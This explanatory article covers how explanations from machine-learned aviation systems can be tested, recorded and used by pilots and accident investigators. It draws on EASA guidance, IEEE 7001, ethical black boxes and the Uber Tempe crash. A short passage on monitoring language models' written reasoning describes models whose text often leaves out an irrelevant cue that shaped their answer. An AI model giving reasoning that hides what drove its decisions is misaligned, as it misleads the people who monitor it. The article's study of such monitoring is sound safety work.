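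Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting a mistake, rephrasing the text, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If a diversion adviser still recommends Lyon after researchers replace its reasoning with filler, the recommendation may not have depended on that reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors to see whether they affect what the model writes next.

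### How an applicant could prove that explanations are valid

EASA lists the limits of human comprehension among the challenges that machine learning raises, but its objective EXP-17 requires valid explanations without giving a method of proof. An applicant with a frozen model could run a test like this:

1. Turn each message into a claim that could be false. For example, "Turning for wind" could mean that the controller would command at least 3 degrees less bank in still air.
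2. Choose situations from the whole operational design domain, including its edges and cases in which the controller makes mistakes.
3. Remove the factor in the message, run the controller again, and check the claim. Then change the factors that the message leaves out, to see whether one of them mattered more.
4. Let the simulated flight continue for as long as the message stays on the display, to find out when it stops being true.

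In the bank-angle example, removing the wind cuts the command from 12 degrees to 6, so the message passes the test. *Position* (2026) describes a similar test for language models, in which researchers change the factors cited as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If an adviser's explanation for diverting is a crosswind but it still diverts in calm air, the explanation fails the test.

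By the same 3/*n* rule as for faultless trials, 300 tests without a false explanation would support a claim that at most about 1% of explanations are false. The tests must use realistic inputs. If engineers set the wind reading to zero while the aircraft still drifts sideways, the situation can't occur in flight, and the controller's response to it may mean little. Simulating the whole flight again in still air takes longer but avoids this problem.

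Passing such a test would not show that the explanations help pilots, since even the correctly calculated shares of 8 and 4 could mislead them. An applicant would therefore also need a forward simulation test with pilots.

### When an imperfect explanation still helps

Rudin objected that users can't tell which explanations are wrong. One reply is that developers can sometimes find where the errors occur. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations are false, and 80 of the false ones are among the 200 that appear in turbulence. If the display withholds explanations in turbulence, 20 of the remaining 800 (2.5%) are false. Given the TU Delft results, a designer might similarly show explanations for the ailerons and rudder but not for the elevator.

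But pilots would then lose explanations in turbulence, when they might want them most.

Young cites a related argument that language models' written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it isn't fully faithful. A warning in the text is more informative than the absence of one. Suppose an irrelevant cue determines 5% of an adviser's recommendations, and its text mentions the cue's influence in 40% of those cases and never mentions it falsely. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 come with a warning. Of the other 980, 30 are still affected, so a recommendation without a warning has about a 3% chance of being affected, compared with 5% overall. If the text mentioned the influence in 90% of affected cases, that chance would fall to about 0.5%. Developers would have to measure how often the text mentions such influences on flight decisions, because in Young's tests the rate varied with the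 model and the kind of hint.

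## What do accident investigators need explained?

Accident investigators have months instead of seconds, so they can use explanations that would be useless in a cockpit. They can question the engineers who built the system, run slow explanation methods and check the answers against one another. At 17 minutes per decision for exact Shapley values, one computer would take about a week to explain all 600 decisions that a controller made in the last minute of a flight.

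Official safety investigators also have a different purpose, which is to prevent further accidents, not to establish who was responsible. EASA limits its guidance on accident recording to their investigations, as defined in EU Regulation 996/2010 and in Annex 13 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged an accident with a wearable robot. Volunteer investigators interviewed witnesses and compared their testimony with the robot's logged data. They had to answer what happened, why it happened, and what changes would stop it from happening again. These resemble Wiener's questions about cockpit automation. Like pilots, investigators need predictions as well as reasons, but their predictions must cover every aircraft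 with the same software, not just what one aircraft will do next.

### What EASA wants recorded

Objective EXP-09 in EASA's concept paper asks applicants to provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain a system's behaviour, and its interactions with the user, after the flight. EASA distinguishes three purposes:

| Purpose | Who uses the data | EASA's example | Crash-protected memory? |
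|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safety in daily use | The organisation operating the system | An airline's flight data monitoring programme | Not required |
| Checking the design in service | The applicant | Detecting drift in the system's inputs | Not required |
| Investigating accidents and incidents | Official safety investigators | Flight data and cockpit voice recorders | Expected on aircraft |

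Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue as long as the system operates. For accidents, EASA wants enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, identify unexpected behaviour, and show when communication or cooperation with the user got worse. This may require voice recordings or images of what the user did. The memory must survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power, and investigators must have the tools to find and read it.

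EASA doesn't list the model's version or internal state among these data. An applicant would probably have to record both anyway, because investigators may not be able to reproduce an output from the inputs alone.

### Separate requirements for users and investigators

The engineering association IEEE has a standard, IEEE 7001-2021, that treats transparency for investigators separately from transparency for users. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists five audiences, each with its own five levels. The other three are certifiers, expert advisers in legal proceedings and the public. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, summarised the draft requirements for robots:

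| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
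| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if … ?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Levels 3 and 4 for users correspond to the two sides of the debate about pilots, and the draft ranks the prediction above the reason. A system can also meet different levels for different audiences. For example, a designer could give pilots a good simulator and save a detailed record of its reasons for investigators.

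A logged reason may be as unfaithful as a displayed one. The group that drafted the standard debated whether a plain log was enough or needed context. Winfield and colleagues noted that to provide context, the system must interpret its own behaviour, which could introduce errors. Investigators should therefore test a logged reason rather than assume it is correct.

### A recorder for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), it would continuously record sensor inputs, outputs to the motors, relevant internal data and the AI's high-level decisions. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard.

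*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let investigators discover "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. This is plausible if the reasoning follows written rules, because each state then has a meaning that an engineer can look up. In a trained network, the internal state may be thousands of numbers with no documented meaning. Investigators need those numbers to repeat the calculation, but can't tell from reading them why the network made its decision.

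### How much data a recorder must hold

A controller that uses only numerical sensor readings is easy to record. If it takes 20 numbers of four bytes each, 50 times a second, its inputs fill four kilobytes a second. Camera systems are much harder. Compare one camera with a conventional flight data recorder that stores 1,024 twelve-bit words a second:

recorder: 1,024 × 12 ÷ 8 = 1,536 bytes a second

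camera: 1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 3 bytes × 30 frames = 186,624,000 bytes a second

The recorder stores about 1.5 kilobytes of data a second, while the colour camera produces about 187 megabytes of uncompressed video, roughly 120,000 times as much. Storing 25 hours of flight would take 138 megabytes for the recorder and almost 17 terabytes for the camera. The recorder's 138 megabytes would hold less than one second of the video.

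Compressing the video a hundredfold would reduce this to about 170 gigabytes, but it would also change the pixels. If the network processed the original images and investigators have only compressed copies, they may get a different output when they rerun the network. Designers could avoid this by compressing the images before the network receives them, so that the recorder and the network get identical data. They would then have to train and test the network on compressed images too.

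Another option is to keep the original video for only the last two minutes, about 22 gigabytes, and a smaller record of the rest of the flight. This would be enough for a landing accident, but not for an error that began half an hour earlier. Alternatively, a recorder could store only the network's outputs, such as a list of the objects it detected. Investigators could then see that the network missed an aircraft, but not whether the aircraft was visible in the image.

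The recorder's crash-protected memory can hold a version number and a short digital fingerprint of the weights instead of the weights themselves, as long as the manufacturer keeps every version that has flown.

### Replaying the flight

Suppose a learned controller takes an aircraft 400 feet above its selected altitude and close to another aircraft. In this invented case, investigators could proceed as follows:

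1. Recover the inputs, the model version and the internal state from before the error.
2. Run the same frozen model on the recorded inputs, and compare its outputs with the recorded ones.
3. Change the inputs to find out which of them caused the late level-off.
4. Trace the behaviour to the training data, the measure of success used in training, or the system's requirements.

The internal state matters if the controller has a memory. At each step *k* it then computes

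(*u*ₖ, *h*ₖ₊₁) = *f*(*x*ₖ, *h*ₖ; *w*),

where *x* is the input, *u* the output, *w* the weights and *h* the memory. Investigators need one recorded value of *h* as a starting point, so the recorder might save it once a minute. If the memory fades quickly, they can start from a guess instead, because any error in it soon disappears.

If investigators rerun the model on the recorded inputs and get the recorded outputs, the computer ran the model correctly, and the cause lies in the inputs or in what the model learned. If the outputs differ, investigators should suspect a hardware fault, the wrong software version or a missing input.

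This comparison is reliable only if the model is deterministic. If rounding or deliberate randomness can change the outputs, a mismatch may not indicate a fault. Investigators could still run the model 1,000 times. If it levelled off late in 30 runs, they would know that it fails about 3% of the time in those conditions, and could check whether a new version fails less often. But they couldn't tell whether the accident was one of those failures or was caused by a hardware fault.

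Next, investigators change the inputs. Suppose the crew had entered a mass ten tonnes too low and the aircraft had a strong tailwind. If the aircraft levels off properly when investigators correct only the mass, and also when they remove only the tailwind, then the error required both. They need a simulator as well as the recording for this step, because once the controller starts to level off earlier, the aircraft follows a different path and the recorded altitudes no longer apply.

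To prevent a recurrence, investigators also have to find out what other conditions cause the problem. They could run 208 simulated climbs, combining mass errors from 0 to 15 tonnes, in one-tonne steps, with tailwinds from 0 to 60 knots, in five-knot steps. Suppose the aircraft overshoots only when the mass error is above eight tonnes and the tailwind is above 30 knots. Engineers and pilots can use that result even if nobody knows how the network produces the overshoot.

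Finally, investigators look for the origin of the behaviour. They might find that every simulated climb in training gave the controller the correct mass, because no requirement covered wrong entries. To test whether this caused the overshoot, engineers could retrain the model ten times with 5,000 extra climbs that include wrong entries, and ten times with 5,000 extra ordinary climbs. They need several runs of each because training starts from random weights. If the overshoot disappears only in the models trained on wrong entries, the missing examples probably caused it.

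Investigators still might not know how the model's weights combine mass and wind. This matters because another wrong entry, such as the aircraft's centre of gravity, might have the same effect. Attribution methods could suggest which inputs to examine, and investigators would have time to check each suggestion by replay.

### What the logs showed in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators examined the system's logs, and the NTSB published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), 20 months after the crash. The car detected objects with radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras. Classifying objects from such data is a typical task for trained networks.

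Uber gave investigators the data and, at their request, a playback of the events. They checked the car's recorded movements against data from Volvo's own control modules. The log showed how the system had classified the woman and predicted her path:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
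| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it predicted a new path without using her earlier positions. It therefore never identified her as crossing the road, although it had detected her for more than five seconds. The designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

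By 1.2 seconds before impact, the Uber car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits. The software then held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid hard braking for false alarms. The operator got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car needed about 140 feet to stop within its braking limits. It was about 160 feet from the point of impact when the system first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, so a correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash.

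Investigators found these faults without explaining the classifier. The log shows that the classification kept changing but doesn't show why. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, which didn't require knowing why the classification changed. Explaining the classifier might still have revealed other objects it would misclassify.

Recordings of the operator mattered just as much. Video showed that she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The Board named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight among the contributing factors. The system's log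 alone would have left out much of this, which supports EASA's request for a record of interactions with the user.

Volvo simulated whether its own emergency braking, which was off while Uber's system drove, would have prevented the crash. It tested 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

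Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018 and reported that the new version would have recognised the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own fix, and because it had changed several parts of the software, the simulation doesn't show which change prevented the crash. To find out, engineers would have to add the changes to the old version one at a time.

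Uber's test cars recorded unusually detailed data. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB says that the lack of any requirement to record how automated driving systems operate is a recurring problem in its investigations.

### Aviation accidents in 2025 and 2026

No aviation investigation from 2025 or 2026 seems to have examined a learned system in similar detail. The closest candidates are investigations of accidents involving Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, but it isn't clear that trained software contributed to any of those accidents.

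On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, workers had put up the crane that morning, about two hours before the first collision. The crane operator was still assessing the first strike when the second drone hit. The NTSB and FAA both opened investigations (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*).

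FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes an onboard perception system that helps the MK30 find a clear landing spot. That system may well be trained, but this doesn't show that a trained component was supposed to detect the crane. If one was, investigators could replay its inputs to check whether the crane appeared in them and whether the component failed to recognise it. Two drones with the same frozen model might also make the same mistake on the same route, so investigators would need to issue a fleet-wide warning quickly.

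Earlier that year, an MK30 suffered substantial damage during a test of its emergency landing function in Pendleton, Oregon. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) reports that staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. Investigators of such an accident would need to know how the landing software interpreted both obstacles, regardless of whether engineers had trained it or written it by hand.

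### How findings reach operators

Uber changed its operating rules as well as its software after the Tempe crash. It put a second person back in each test car, lowered the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, and limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. These changes reduced the risk from both the errors in the log and errors that nobody had yet found.

Operators can also change their procedures before investigators finish. Amazon planned to resume flights in Tolleson two days after the collisions, with added visual inspections, while the federal investigation continued, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025).

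In the invented altitude case, the airline could tell pilots to check the entered mass again whenever the tailwind exceeds 30 knots. Instructors could explain why on the ground, so that pilots would be ready to level off by hand if the controller started leveling off late. This is the latent explainability that EASA describes, and the explanation comes from a tested finding instead of a display.

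Alternatively, the manufacturer could exclude tailwinds above 30 knots from the controller's operational design domain until it has a new version. If 4% of climbs have such a tailwind, pilots would have to fly those climbs without the controller. The mass check would take a few seconds and keep the controller available, but it would depend on pilots remembering to do it. The airline could use its routine flight data to count how often they forget, and impose the tailwind limit if they forget too often.
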